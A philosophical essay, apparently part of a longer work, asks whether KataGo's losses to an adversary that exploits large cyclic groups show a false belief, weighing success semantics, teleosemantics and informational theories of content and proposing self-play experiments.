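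An experiment with networks that never used self-play on the full-sized board helps separate these explanations. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025; the second author is a different Wu) compared two ten-block networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. One used only convolutional blocks, while three of the other's ten blocks were transformers. Both learned from the same one million games between strong human amateurs.

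The researchers then took 24 positions with rings from the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo, and each network played on from each position 30 times against the adversary. The attack succeeded in 70 percent of games against the purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. A network trained only on human games therefore also has the weakness, so self-play can't be necessary for it. Both networks are much weaker than KataGo at its best, though, so some of these losses may be due to ordinary bad play.

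The networks' predictions of who would own the stones in the ring are more direct evidence. Predictions range from −1 to 1, so predicting 0 for every stone, which favours neither side, gives a mean squared error of 1, and the worst possible error is 4. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it tended to assign the stones to the wrong player with some confidence. The mixed network's error was much lower, at 1.07, but still slightly worse than predicting 0 for every stone.

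Changing the architecture thus seems to affect how severe the problem is, but doesn't remove it. However, Ju and colleagues used an adversary trained only against KataGo. The same adversary also did badly against Tseng and colleagues' transformer until it trained against the transformer, after which it won most of its games. The mixed network's advantage might also shrink if the adversary trained against it.

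A shortage of examples is the only factor common to all these cases. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are uncommon in human games and in self-play, and KataGo's judgements of them began to improve once Wu added such positions to its training. The shortage explains why training doesn't correct the error, but not why KataGo overrates the rings, since a network with no experience of them could just as well underrate them. Overcounting would explain why it overrates them, so Wu's mechanism is worth taking seriously even though convolutions turned out not to be necessary for the error.

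### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026. According to the update notices on its training site, 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official version to support them, and the new networks were stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On August 25 the developers added the first transformers to the main training run. By September 15 they reported that training was fast and going well, though they suspected that a training problem was still limiting the networks. The highest-rated network in the run is now a transformer.

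The notices don't mention cyclic groups, and there appears to be no published test of the new networks on them. The networks' high ratings don't show whether they judge these groups correctly, because the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, which seldom attack cyclic groups. Even a good test result would be hard to attribute to the new architecture, since the training run already includes cyclic positions. To separate the effects of architecture and data, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on the same games, with and without added cyclic positions, and then train a new adversary against each network.

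## The view that KataGo has a false belief: truth as what makes action succeed

A player who leaves a group undefended acts as if the group were safe. *Success semantics*, a philosophical theory of what beliefs are about, defines a belief as true when acting on it would succeed. KataGo leaves its cyclic group undefended and loses the game, so by this definition it seems to have acted on a false belief. The theory suits a Go program because it does not require the believer to have language, and one can apply it without knowing how the network counts liberties.

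### Caterpillars and cookies

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed this idea in his half of Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). A chicken that has had bad experiences with one kind of caterpillar stops eating it. Someone might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous; otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggests that any actions that are useful if and only if $p$ holds could count as a belief that $p$, and that this belief is true if $p$ holds.

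Ramsey gave the chicken one paragraph and then turned to beliefs that people express in words, which he analysed differently. In 1990 J. T. Whyte dropped that restriction and proposed a theory of all beliefs. Whyte also made a belief an inner state that causes actions together with a desire, whereas the chicken's belief consists of its behaviour. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses Whyte's principle at length. If $A(B,D)$ is the action that belief $B$ and desire $D$ cause together, then the truth condition of $B$ is the condition $p$ such that

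$$\text{for every desire } D,\ \text{if } p \text{ holds, then } A(B,D) \text{ fulfils } D.$$

Suppose someone believes there are cookies in the cupboard. If she wants to eat them, she opens the cupboard, and if she wants to keep them from a child, she locks it. The two actions have little in common, but both get her what she wants if the cookies are there.

Several philosophers think the theory works better for animals than for people. Nanay notes that José Luis Bermúdez, who wrote a book on thought without language, is less critical of the theory when it covers only what animals represent. Nanay's own version covers any animal that can chase prey or run from a predator. KataGo is not an animal, but these views at least allow the theory to apply to something without language.

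### The neglected ring as an action that fails

In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the ring at move 189, but it played elsewhere on the board. That move is the action to explain. KataGo's goal was to win, and the ring was so large that losing it meant losing the game. The move would therefore have served its purpose if the ring could survive with White to play next. The ring could not survive, and KataGo lost the game.

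On this analysis, KataGo's false belief is that the ring would stay alive if Black played elsewhere or, in a player's terms, that the ring didn't need a move yet. This is narrower than the belief that the ring was alive, which was true before move 189, because it was Black's turn and Black could still save the ring. After move 189 no defence could save it against correct play, so KataGo's continued neglect of the ring was no longer an avoidable mistake.

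On Ramsey's version, the belief is just the pattern of behaviour, so KataGo believes that its ring needs no move even if nothing in the network is about the ring. That standard is too weak, because it would count a program with no information about the ring as having a false belief about it. Whyte's version requires an inner state that makes KataGo neglect the ring, so it is the version that bears on whether KataGo misrepresents the board.

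### Safe, unattacked or simply winning

The move elsewhere could also have succeeded because White never attacked the ring, or because Black had enough points without it, as JBXKata005 did in its one win against Pelrine. So KataGo's belief could be "the ring needs no move", "White will not attack it" or "this move keeps me winning". All three were false at move 189, so a defender of the theory can say that KataGo believed something false without choosing between them. But only the first is specifically about the ring, and the second is about the opponent.

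Ramsey asked for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for success. That requirement doesn't single out the ring either, since a player can neglect a doomed ring and still win because nobody attacks it. For a single action, the only condition that meets the requirement is that the action will succeed.

González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, accepts that success semantics works for beliefs of this kind, such as the belief that one can drink from a certain glass. The difficulty is extending it to ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that the glass contains water. KataGo's value estimate for the position after a move resembles the belief about drinking, because it is roughly an estimate of whether the move will lead to a win. Success semantics therefore applies quite naturally to KataGo's confidence that it is winning, but it is harder to apply to a belief about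 the ring.

The usual method is to compare several actions that depend on the same belief. González de Prado Salas uses the example of believing that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone with this belief might cook pasta in the water or use it to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and enough salt would spoil only the calibration. Both actions need the water to be boiling, so that stays in the content of the belief, while the pasta and the salt are left out.

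But some obstacles affect both actions. At very low air pressure, water boils at too low a temperature for either purpose, and someone might knock over the pot. However many actions one compares, they could all share another obstacle, so the comparison never isolates the belief that the water is boiling.

This objection is weaker in Go. Leaving aside crashes and time limits, nothing off the board can affect the result, so only a sequence of legal moves can stop a plan from working. The number of such sequences is enormous but finite. Comparing how KataGo treats its own rings and its opponent's could also rule out some of the candidate contents. If the state that makes KataGo leave its own ring undefended also makes it pass up chances to capture an opponent's ring, "White will not attack it" can't be the content in both cases. Leaving the opponent's ring alone makes sense only if an attack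 would fail or wouldn't be worth the moves.

González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is worse for animals and young children, because they use each representation for only a few kinds of action. KataGo can play on any empty point, but it always plays to win the game. Whyte's principle refers to every desire that a belief could combine with, and it isn't obvious that KataGo has even one desire.

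### Whether KataGo has a desire to win

Whyte's account of desire starts with basic cases such as hunger. Eating ends hunger and makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever got it the food, and these two effects help to determine what hunger is a desire for. KataGo fits this account poorly. In a match, a loss ends the game just as a win does, and neither changes the network's weights. Game results do change the weights during training, but the network is trained to predict those results, not rewarded for winning.

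On a less demanding account, a desire is a state that leads an agent to take whatever action it believes will bring about a certain outcome. KataGo's search similarly favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Suppose an engineer changed the search to favour low estimates on KataGo's turns. The policy head would still propose good moves, but with enough visits KataGo would steer towards positions it rates as lost. Its goal would have changed without any change to the network. This is close to the division between belief and desire that Whyte's principle requires, so KataGo plausibly has a goal in this sense.

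The argument depends on search, because without it KataGo follows its policy head and has no separate preference to reverse. Any goal it has in that case must come from how training shaped the policy head. The cyclic attack works with and without search, so a defender of the false-belief view needs either two accounts of KataGo's goal or one that covers both cases.

The philosopher Jake Chandler objects that Whyte's theory is circular. To find a belief's truth condition, one must know what would fulfil every desire the belief could combine with, but Whyte wanted to use the truth conditions of beliefs to work out what fulfils the less basic desires. This problem for people may not arise for KataGo, because KataGo has only the goal of winning and a slight preference for larger margins, so there may be no further desires to work out.

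The disadvantage of a single goal is that it leaves the content of the belief less definite. A player who only wants to win will neglect a ring that is safe, and also a ring that is doomed but expendable. An experimenter could separate these cases by giving KataGo a second goal of keeping the ring whatever the score. To do this, the search could maximise the ownership head's prediction for the points of the ring. If the program still ignored the ring when the ring needed a defensive move, the reason couldn't be that it treated the ring as expendable. However, this would test the ownership head, which plays no part in KataGo's normal choice of moves.

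### Another false belief, or none

An action usually depends on several beliefs, so its failure doesn't show which of them was false. KataGo might have represented the danger to its ring correctly but wrongly expected White to answer its move elsewhere before capturing the ring. Or it might have wrongly expected to rescue the ring later by capturing some of the surrounding stones. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, argues that no single fact guarantees success, because an agent's other beliefs may always misdirect the action.

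The standard reply is that each belief helps produce many actions, in combination with different beliefs each time. If $B_1$ produces one action with $B_2$ and $B_3$, and another with $B_4$ and $B_5$, we can work out what $B_1$ contributes by comparing when each action succeeds. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

Wu's minimal pairs come close to doing this by experiment, since KataGo misjudges the position with a closed loop but not the nearly identical one with a broken loop. If KataGo were only overestimating what a move elsewhere would achieve, it should misjudge both positions. The error must therefore depend on the loop. It could still be a mistake about rescuing the ring later, since closing the loop could also affect how the network judges a race between the ring and the stones around it.

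The possibility that KataGo has no belief about the danger at all is harder to deal with. Robert Brandom pointed out in 1994 that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's version, someone rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but she fails to get them because she doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. KataGo might likewise be accurate about everything it represents but not represent whether this ring can survive.

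Whyte replied that people act only if they also believe that nothing will get in the way. If something does, that belief is false. Nanay objects that there are two ways to understand this extra belief, and neither works:

- It might be the belief that someone needs in order to be motivated to act. But people often try things that they think may fail, so all they need is to believe that they have a chance. That belief can be true even when the action fails.
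- It might be whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others. Then the principle is true by definition and explains nothing.

Dokic and Engel, two other defenders of success semantics, suggest instead that the belief is implicit. Someone who succeeds in drinking from a flask is in a position to know that it had no hole, even if she never thought about it. González de Prado Salas points out that this helps only when the action succeeds. Someone who fails to drink because the flask has a hole isn't in a position to know that it has none, so the account doesn't show that she has the false belief that success semantics requires.

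KataGo is unusual here because it has something like Whyte's extra belief. An estimated chance of winning above 99 percent leaves almost no chance that any obstacle will prevent a win. KataGo doesn't need such a high estimate to act, since it also plays on when its estimate is low, but the estimate does guide its choice of move.

This establishes a misjudgement, but it weakens the case for a false belief about the ring. If the estimate of winning is wrong, that is enough to explain the failure without a separate state about the ring. It is also unclear what makes a probability false. Ramsey left partial belief to the theory of probability, and a 99 percent estimate is compatible with losing one game in a hundred. The estimate is inaccurate for games against the adversary, which KataGo nearly always loses, but it may be accurate for games between copies of KataGo.

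Another objection is that a belief defined by success can't explain success or failure. If "KataGo falsely believed that the ring needed no move" only meant that its move failed, it wouldn't explain the loss. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* attributes this objection to Peter Godfrey-Smith and replies that content can still explain success. For KataGo, the objection is serious if the belief's content comes only from the move that needs explaining. But if the content comes from how KataGo treats groups in many other games, then saying that it applied the same judgement to a ring, where it was false, helps explain the loss.

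### When neglect goes unpunished

KataGo plays very few of its games against opponents who know about the attack, and against anyone else it will often win even if it neglects a vulnerable ring. Whyte's principle allows for this, because it requires true beliefs to lead to success but doesn't require false ones to lead to failure. González de Prado Salas gives the example of someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because her watch is an hour fast. Whyte and others reply that *all* the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true, though some may succeed by luck even if it is false.

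For KataGo, "all the actions" would have to include moves against opponents it may never meet. Go at least makes this clear, because we can define guaranteed success the way we define a living group, as something that holds against every opponent. Under that definition, neglecting a vulnerable ring is always a mistake, whether or not anyone punishes it. Even then, a safe ring doesn't guarantee a win, because KataGo also has to answer later threats correctly and avoid losing the game elsewhere on the board.

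On Nanay's account, the correctness of a representation only has to make success more likely, not guarantee it. Suppose, as an invented example, that KataGo neglects 1,000 rings, half of them safe and half vulnerable. Its opponents attack one ring in ten, regardless of whether it is safe, and capture every vulnerable ring they attack. KataGo wins exactly when it keeps its ring.

| Condition | KataGo's win rate if it holds | KataGo's win rate if it doesn't |
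|---|---|---|
| The ring is safe | 100% | 90% |
| The opponent will not attack the ring | 100% | 50% |
| The opponent will not capture the ring | 100% | 0% |

All three conditions make a win more likely, but the ring's safety makes the least difference. If the content is the condition that makes the most difference, KataGo predicts that nobody will capture the ring, which is right 95 percent of the time against these opponents. If every opponent attacks, as the adversary does, the ring survives in exactly the games in which it is safe, so we can no longer tell these two conditions apart.

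González de Prado Salas raises the same objection with a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is where the frog represents it to be. But it is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the same hemisphere, or if there is no gust of wind. Nobody would say that the frog represents those things.

Adopting Nanay's account also means giving up the claim that the state is a belief. The account covers only states that immediately guide an action. In his example, a person practises throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to one side. When she takes the goggles off, she misses at first and then adjusts, although her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same. Nanay concludes that the state guiding her throw isn't a belief. He also requires that the action be more likely to succeed if the state is correct, whatever else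 the agent gets wrong. A state about the ring of stones wouldn't meet this requirement, because being right about the ring doesn't help KataGo if it is about to lose another large group. The account better fits KataGo's final preference for a particular move, but that preference isn't specifically about the ring.

The example with 1,000 rings shows that the content of KataGo's belief depends on who its opponents are. This is consistent with Whyte's success semantics, which Shojaeenejad (2017) describes as an account of *broad* content, meaning content that depends on an agent's surroundings as well as its internal states. But it would be strange if KataGo's belief changed from a prediction about its opponents to a judgement about the ring because someone entered it in a match against the adversary. A defender of the theory needs a principled way to decide which opponents count.

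Blackburn's version comes closest to providing one. He asks what explains an agent's successes when it typically succeeds, so his version doesn't need truth to guarantee success. When KataGo leaves a group alone and goes on to win, the usual reason is presumably that the group was safe, often because it had two eyes. If one state guides KataGo's treatment of all groups, those ordinary successes make the state about safety, and it is false when KataGo treats a vulnerable ring the same way. Wins that depend on an opponent missing the capture would count as luck.

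This is the best case for a false belief about the ring, but it needs two things that success semantics doesn't supply. The first is evidence from inside KataGo that it uses the same state for rings and ordinary groups, because similar behaviour could come from different states. The second is a way to decide which successes are typical. González de Prado Salas doubts that anyone can do this without already assuming what the state represents. Counting cases isn't enough, since an unpunished mistake can be common. KataGo's training is an obvious place to look for the standard, because it determined which judgements the network kept. But then what the state represents depends on what training selected it to do, and is no longer determined by whether KataGo's moves succeed.

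## The view that the error is a failure of function

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain mental content in terms of function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. On these theories, some states likewise have the function of corresponding to a condition in the world, and such a state misrepresents when it occurs but the condition doesn't hold. If training gave KataGo a state with the function of corresponding to safe groups, that state is false when it occurs for a doomed ring. It is false even if the opponent never attacks, so unpunished mistakes are less of a problem for teleosemantics than for success semantics.

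In most of these theories, a thing's function depends on its history. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because natural selection favoured such glands for doing so. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

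### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The target is usually an insect, but a frog will also snap at a moving pellet. Whether the frog misrepresents the pellet depends on what its visual state represents, and teleosemantic theories differ on that.

Ruth Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), looks at what the users of the state need. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, explains that she treats a representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog. It fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means that there is frog food at that place, and the state is false when the frog snaps at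 a pellet.

Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), argues instead that a state represents what its producer was selected for responding to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for responding to that. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. The pellet fits that description, so the state is true. A frog can still misrepresent on this account. If its thalamus, a part of the brain, is damaged, it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

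On both accounts, the frog gets nothing from the pellet, but the accounts differ on whether anything in the frog is false. The dispute is old, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that no proposed solution is convincing.

### Training as a source of functions

KataGo didn't evolve, so a teleosemantic account of it needs functions that come from training. Shea (2018) allows for such functions in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea defines a *task function* as an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to varied inputs and under varied conditions. A designer must also have intended the outcome, or some process must have *stabilised* it, as learning does when feedback on an outcome makes a system more likely to produce it again. For example, a child might learn to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making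 the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, whatever its evolutionary history.

A state's content depends on how the system achieves such outcomes. Roughly, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains the system's success. The condition doesn't have to cause the state. For example, if flies tend to land on patches of light, a state that responds to the light could represent where a fly will be.

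In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies to artificial systems the idea that learning can produce functions. Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones. A feature of the network then has the function of producing the effect that led training to preserve it. Butlin concedes that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, since selection acts on populations while training modifies one system. But in both cases, a feature's effects help explain why it is there. That history remains after training stops, so a fixed version of KataGo can still have functions during a match.

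Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. A system has a goal if it learns to choose outputs because they lead to more reward later. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned by comparing its answer for each image with the correct label. It has the function of classifying images, but it has no goal, because its answers don't affect which images come next.

KataGo's value head learns much as AlexNet did, from positions labelled with the results of games. But KataGo's moves also determine which positions come next, and its search looks for moves that lead to wins. On Butlin's account, then, the value head plausibly has the function of predicting results, while the whole program has the goal of winning. An estimate can predict the result correctly and still not help the program win.

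Deriving content from history has an odd consequence. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a file identical to KataGo's weights. The resulting program would lose the same cyclic groups, but its weights would have no functions from training, so they could not misrepresent anything on that basis. Shea accepts this kind of result for simple systems, because nothing distinguishes success from failure until a system has had some feedback. Critics can reply that the same weights explain the same losses, whatever their history. A defender has to say that history explains something more, such as why the network has a state that works so well for ordinary groups.

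### What a state about the ring would represent

The theories can be compared by assuming that one state inside the network, here called the *safety state*, guides how KataGo treats every group, whether or not the group forms a ring. Nobody has shown that KataGo has such a state.

On Millikan's account, the consumers of the safety state are the search and the later layers of the network. During training, leaving a group alone usually worked because the group could survive without another move. The safety state therefore means "this group needs no move", which is false of the ring at move 189 of Pelrine's annotated game.

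Critics object that this method makes contents too specific. Eating a fly helped earlier frogs only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was standing nearby, but the frog surely doesn't represent all that. Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer is sensitive to signals that carry the relevant information, and the frog's visual system isn't.

The same reply could weaken the claim about KataGo. The input contains every stone, and so the information needed to work out that the ring is in danger. But the network may not be sensitive to that information when a group forms a large loop. A defender of the claim can say that the network only needs to be sensitive to signs of safety in general, as the frog is to signs of food, and that these signs may sometimes mislead it.

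Neander's account may give the safety state a different content. If Wu's hypothesis about counting is right, the network responds to a total that it passes from stone to stone, and this total comes out too high on a loop. The state's content would then be "this group has a high total", which is a proxy for safety and is true of the doomed ring.

But unlike the frog, which can't detect nutrition at all, KataGo distinguishes living from dead groups in a huge variety of shapes. Neander also allows that a system may respond to one thing as a means of responding to another. People see a chair by responding to the light it reflects, but they represent the chair, not the light. Similarly, the network might respond to totals as a means of responding to safety.

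Neander's theory may not cover judgements about future play, because she proposed it for perception and it requires a causal connection. The chair causes the light to reach the eye in that pattern, but a group's safety is a fact about what the players can do next, and it doesn't cause the stones to be where they are.

Shea's account avoids this problem, because a correlation between the state and safety is enough. In ordinary games, a high total helps KataGo win only because it correlates with safety. Safety therefore explains the wins more directly than the total does, so the state represents the group as safe. Shea also rejects Neander's 1995 argument that a frog snapping at the wrong thing makes no error if its detection mechanism is working properly. On Shea's view, a state can be false because the environment differs from the one in which the system learned, even if every part works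 as it should. KataGo fits this description, since its network computes exactly what its weights specify when it misjudges a ring.

### The ownership head

The ownership head needs separate treatment because KataGo does not use its output to choose moves. If the head's function depends on what training selected it to respond to, it can still have the function of responding to patterns that precede Black owning a point, even if nothing in KataGo uses the result.

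On Millikan's account, it matters a great deal that the ownership output has no consumer within KataGo during a match. It has consumers elsewhere, including players who use ownership maps to analyse their games. This use could give the output content, but a false prediction on a player's screen doesn't explain why KataGo neglected its ring.

Training on the ownership target still affects the choice of moves indirectly, because it changes the earlier layers, which the policy and value heads share. Wu introduced the target to give the network feedback on particular areas of the board, so if the network has a state about the safety of particular groups, ownership training probably helped to shape it.

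The ownership head's target also poses a problem, because a point's final owner depends on how the game goes. In self-play, Black may still own a doomed ring at the end because White never tries to capture it. The head's prediction that Black will own the ring would then be correct. The same problem affects the value head, whose output does guide KataGo's play.

### When both sides share the blind spot

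If Black neglects a ring that needs a move, White can capture it and win with correct play. But in self-play, White is also KataGo. If it treats the ring as safe too, it may never attack, and Black will win. An estimate of 99 percent for Black would then accurately predict the outcome of the kind of game the value head trained on.

This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental result. Let $v$ be the value head's estimate that Black wins from a given position, and let $q$ be the proportion of games Black would win from there if KataGo played both sides. Leaving aside games without a result, the average training penalty is

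$$-q\ln v-(1-q)\ln(1-v),$$

which is lowest when $v=q$, whichever side would win with correct play.

If White captures the ring and wins in 400 of 1,000 self-play games, $q$ is 0.6. The average penalty is then about 1.85 for an estimate of 0.99 and 0.67 for an estimate of 0.6, so training on these games would lower an estimate of 0.99. Whether the value head fails at its own task therefore depends on how often KataGo, playing White against itself, captures the ring and wins.

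The dependence on KataGo's own play is normal for this kind of learning. As Butlin notes, the value of an action in reinforcement learning depends on what the system will do afterwards. In self-play, it also depends on what the opposing copy will do. This leaves at least three candidates for what a high estimate represents:

| What the estimate could represent | During self-play training | In the lost position, against the adversary |
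|---|---|---|
| Black will win this game | Usually true when the estimate is high | False in nearly every game |
| Black would win if KataGo played both sides | Same as the row above | Unknown without a test |
| Black wins with correct play on both sides | Often agrees with the result, but not always | False |

Training can't distinguish between the first two candidates, because KataGo's opponent in self-play is always a copy of itself. The input also doesn't identify the opponent, so the network can't give a different estimate when it plays the adversary.

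A defender of the third candidate could point out that KataGo's opponents in training, which were copies of itself, improved from random play to a level above any human's. Judgements that kept working against all of them presumably did so because they were close to the truth about correct play. But a judgement that every copy shared would also have kept working, whether or not it was true. And if only recent selection determines a trait's function, as some philosophers say to explain why a penguin's flippers aren't for flying, the games against the latest copies matter most.

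If KataGo almost never captures its own doomed rings, the estimate is accurate by the standard of the value head's training. It can be false only by another standard, and two are plausible.

The search provides one of them. It uses the estimate to choose moves that will win the game KataGo is playing, so the estimate has to correspond to how that game will go, and against the adversary it doesn't. This is a real error on Millikan's account, and Butlin's idea that the whole program has a goal supports this. But the error is about whether KataGo will beat this particular opponent. The same estimate for the same position would be accurate against a copy of KataGo, even though correct play would still capture the ring.

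The other standard, which comes from design, does apply to the ring. KataGo is meant to beat copies of itself, but people also use it to find good moves, and for that purpose an estimate is wrong if it depends on the opponent missing a capture. Shea counts intentional design as a source of task functions but sets it aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because design depends on what the designer already has in mind. A stuck fuel gauge can misrepresent an empty tank by this standard, because people built it to show how much fuel there is. If KataGo misrepresents the ring only by this standard, its error is real but is more like the gauge's error than a false belief of its own.

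### Playing KataGo against itself

An experiment could measure $q$ by starting from positions just after KataGo's last chance to save a ring, with the attacker to move. Wang and colleagues have published many of the adversary's games, and Pelrine identified the last chance in some of the games he analysed. The version of KataGo that lost would play both sides to the end, many times from each position. The experimenter would count how often the attacking side captured the ring and how often it won.

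The number of visits and the amount of randomness should match those in the training games, because those games supplied the value head's target. A second set of games could use match settings. Both sets need some randomness, or KataGo might repeat much the same game. If the true win rate is 99 percent, an estimate from 1,000 games from one position has a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish 99 percent from 95.

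Captures should be counted separately from wins, because a player can lose a ring and still win. Counting captures also tests the ownership head, since the same games show who ends up with the ring's points. It would also be useful to compare minimal pairs, positions that differ only in whether the loop is closed. If KataGo regularly captures a doomed group when the loop is broken but rarely when it is closed, it has the blind spot when attacking too.

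The result of the test is hard to predict. White might fill some of the ring's liberties for other reasons, until the capture was close enough for the search to find. Black might also save the ring by accident, with a move made for another purpose. If captures are common, the value head is wrong by its own standard, without any appeal to correct play or to KataGo's design. If they are very rare, the case for misrepresentation depends on those other standards.

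Wang and colleagues found that in games KataGo lost to the adversary, it predicted the result much less accurately for most of the game than in ordinary self-play. However, those games differ from self-play in both their positions and the opponent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent. KataGo also became harder to exploit after retraining in which some self-play games began from cyclic positions, which suggests that at least some of those games or searches revealed the danger.

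### Shapes almost absent from training

Even if the safety state has a function for ordinary groups, that function may not extend to large rings, because training included so few of them whose safety was in doubt.

Millikan's account can cover new cases because it assigns contents by a general rule. Beavers splash their tails to warn each other of danger, and a splash means that there is danger at that place and time, even if no beaver has splashed there before. If the safety state follows a rule on which its occurrence for any group means that the group needs no move, then it means the same for a ring.

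However, KataGo's past successes also fit a rule that leaves rings out. Shea's reply is that artificial conditions of this sort make poor causal explanations. An ordinary group survives because the opponent can't capture it, and adding "and it isn't a large ring" doesn't help explain why. Like the oxygen that earlier frogs needed to catch flies, the absence of rings was a background condition of past successes, not part of what the state represents. When a ring appears, that condition no longer holds and the state can be false.

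Shea's reply is less effective against the possibility that the state represents how a copy of KataGo will play. "A copy will not capture this group" describes what happened in a game that KataGo won in self-play, so it isn't an artificial addition to the explanation of that win. The reply therefore helps extend the function to rings but doesn't show that the function concerns correct play.

A closer comparison for Neander's account is the philosopher Paul Pietroski's story of the *kimu*, imaginary creatures that can't see colours until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu like being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to look at something red, which keeps them away from predators in the valley. If someone plants a red flag among the predators, the kimu will walk towards it. Millikan says that their brain state represents that there are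 fewer predators in that direction, so it is false in this case. On Neander's account, the state represents red and is true.

Neander holds that selection can favour a system only for causal sensitivities that earlier versions actually had. If no earlier network distinguished safe large rings of stones from doomed ones, training can't have selected KataGo's network for making that distinction.

Someone who thinks KataGo misrepresents the board can still use Neander's account, because it doesn't require selection to have covered every case separately. Human colour vision responds to red in general, but an unusual background can make something look red when it isn't. Neander's account seems to count this as misrepresentation, even though the person's eyes are healthy. A ring could mislead KataGo in the same way if training selected the network for responding to safety in general. But if the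 network only ever responded to a total that usually goes with safety, its state more plausibly represents that total, and may be true of the ring.

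## The view that the network is right about something else

If Wu is right that KataGo counts a ring's liberties repeatedly, its total is the wrong number of liberties but exactly the right number of *routes*. A route is a path, up to some maximum length, that runs along the group's stones without turning back and ends at a liberty. The twelve-stone ring described earlier has only three liberties, but stone 3 has twelve routes of up to 24 steps, and the procedure gives a total of twelve.

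In a group without a loop, the number of routes equals the number of liberties, leaving aside liberties that touch several stones, so the number of routes is a useful guide to whether the group will live. On a ring, the two numbers differ. A state that occurs whenever a group has many routes might therefore represent only that the group has many routes. This proxy content would be true even of a doomed ring, so the state would not be false, although KataGo would still lose the ring.

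Nobody has found such a state in KataGo, so the argument is about what it would represent if it existed. For simplicity, suppose it is either on or off, and call it the *count state*.

### Content as information

The proxy reading follows naturally from *informational theories*, on which a state's content depends on what the state carries information about. Fred Dretske published an influential version in 1981. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes the information in a signal as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in some lawful way. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, sets out the exact definition. For a receiver who already knows $k$, a signal $r$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if

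$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(p \mid k) < 1.$$

A signal doesn't carry information about something it matches only by coincidence. A thermometer carries information about its own room, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading wouldn't change if only the other room cooled down. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. Dretske takes a signal's content to be the most specific piece, the one that isn't already contained in another.

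By this definition, the count state can't mean that a group is alive. When the state is on, the probability that the group has many routes is 1, but the probability that it is alive is less than 1, because doomed rings also turn the state on.

But this standard makes it too easy to be right. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire, whereas a belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers therefore generally look for a kind of content that goes beyond such natural signs. On this theory, every state is true of whatever it carries information about, so the fact that the count state is true of the ring isn't evidence that KataGo is right about anything in particular.

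### "Alive" or "alive or a loop"

Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) argued that this difficulty affects causal theories of content in general. Suppose that two kinds of situation, $S$ and $T$, both cause a state $R$. Then $R$ correlates better with "$S$ or $T$" than with $S$ alone. If the best correlation fixes the content, $R$ means "$S$ or $T$", and it is true even when $T$ causes it. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Living groups and doomed rings both activate the count state, so a causal theory has to explain why that state doesn't mean "alive or a large loop".

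A small difference in correlation is enough to change the content of the count state from "alive" to "alive or a large ring". In an invented example, 7,000 of 10,000 groups are alive and 3,000 are dead, including ten large rings. The count state is on for every living group and for those ten rings, and off for the rest. When it is on, the group is alive 99.86 percent of the time, and alive or a large ring 100 percent of the time.

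One response is to drop the requirement of a perfect correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a theory on which a belief has a certain content if the two are positively correlated, which allows for misrepresentation. In the example, the count state raises the probability that a group is alive from 70 percent to 99.86 percent, so "alive" qualifies as its content, but so do "alive or a large ring" and "many routes". Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief with the simpler content over one with the disjunctive content, so the theory again needs selection to choose between contents when correlation doesn't.

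Another response is to prefer contents that aren't disjunctions. The philosopher Peter Schulte proposes this for perception, but Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, objects that it is an ad hoc addition to the theory. Even if the preference is justified, it rules out only "alive or a large loop". "Many routes" is a single property that explains why both living groups and doomed rings activate the state, so it is a more serious rival to "alive" than the disjunction is.

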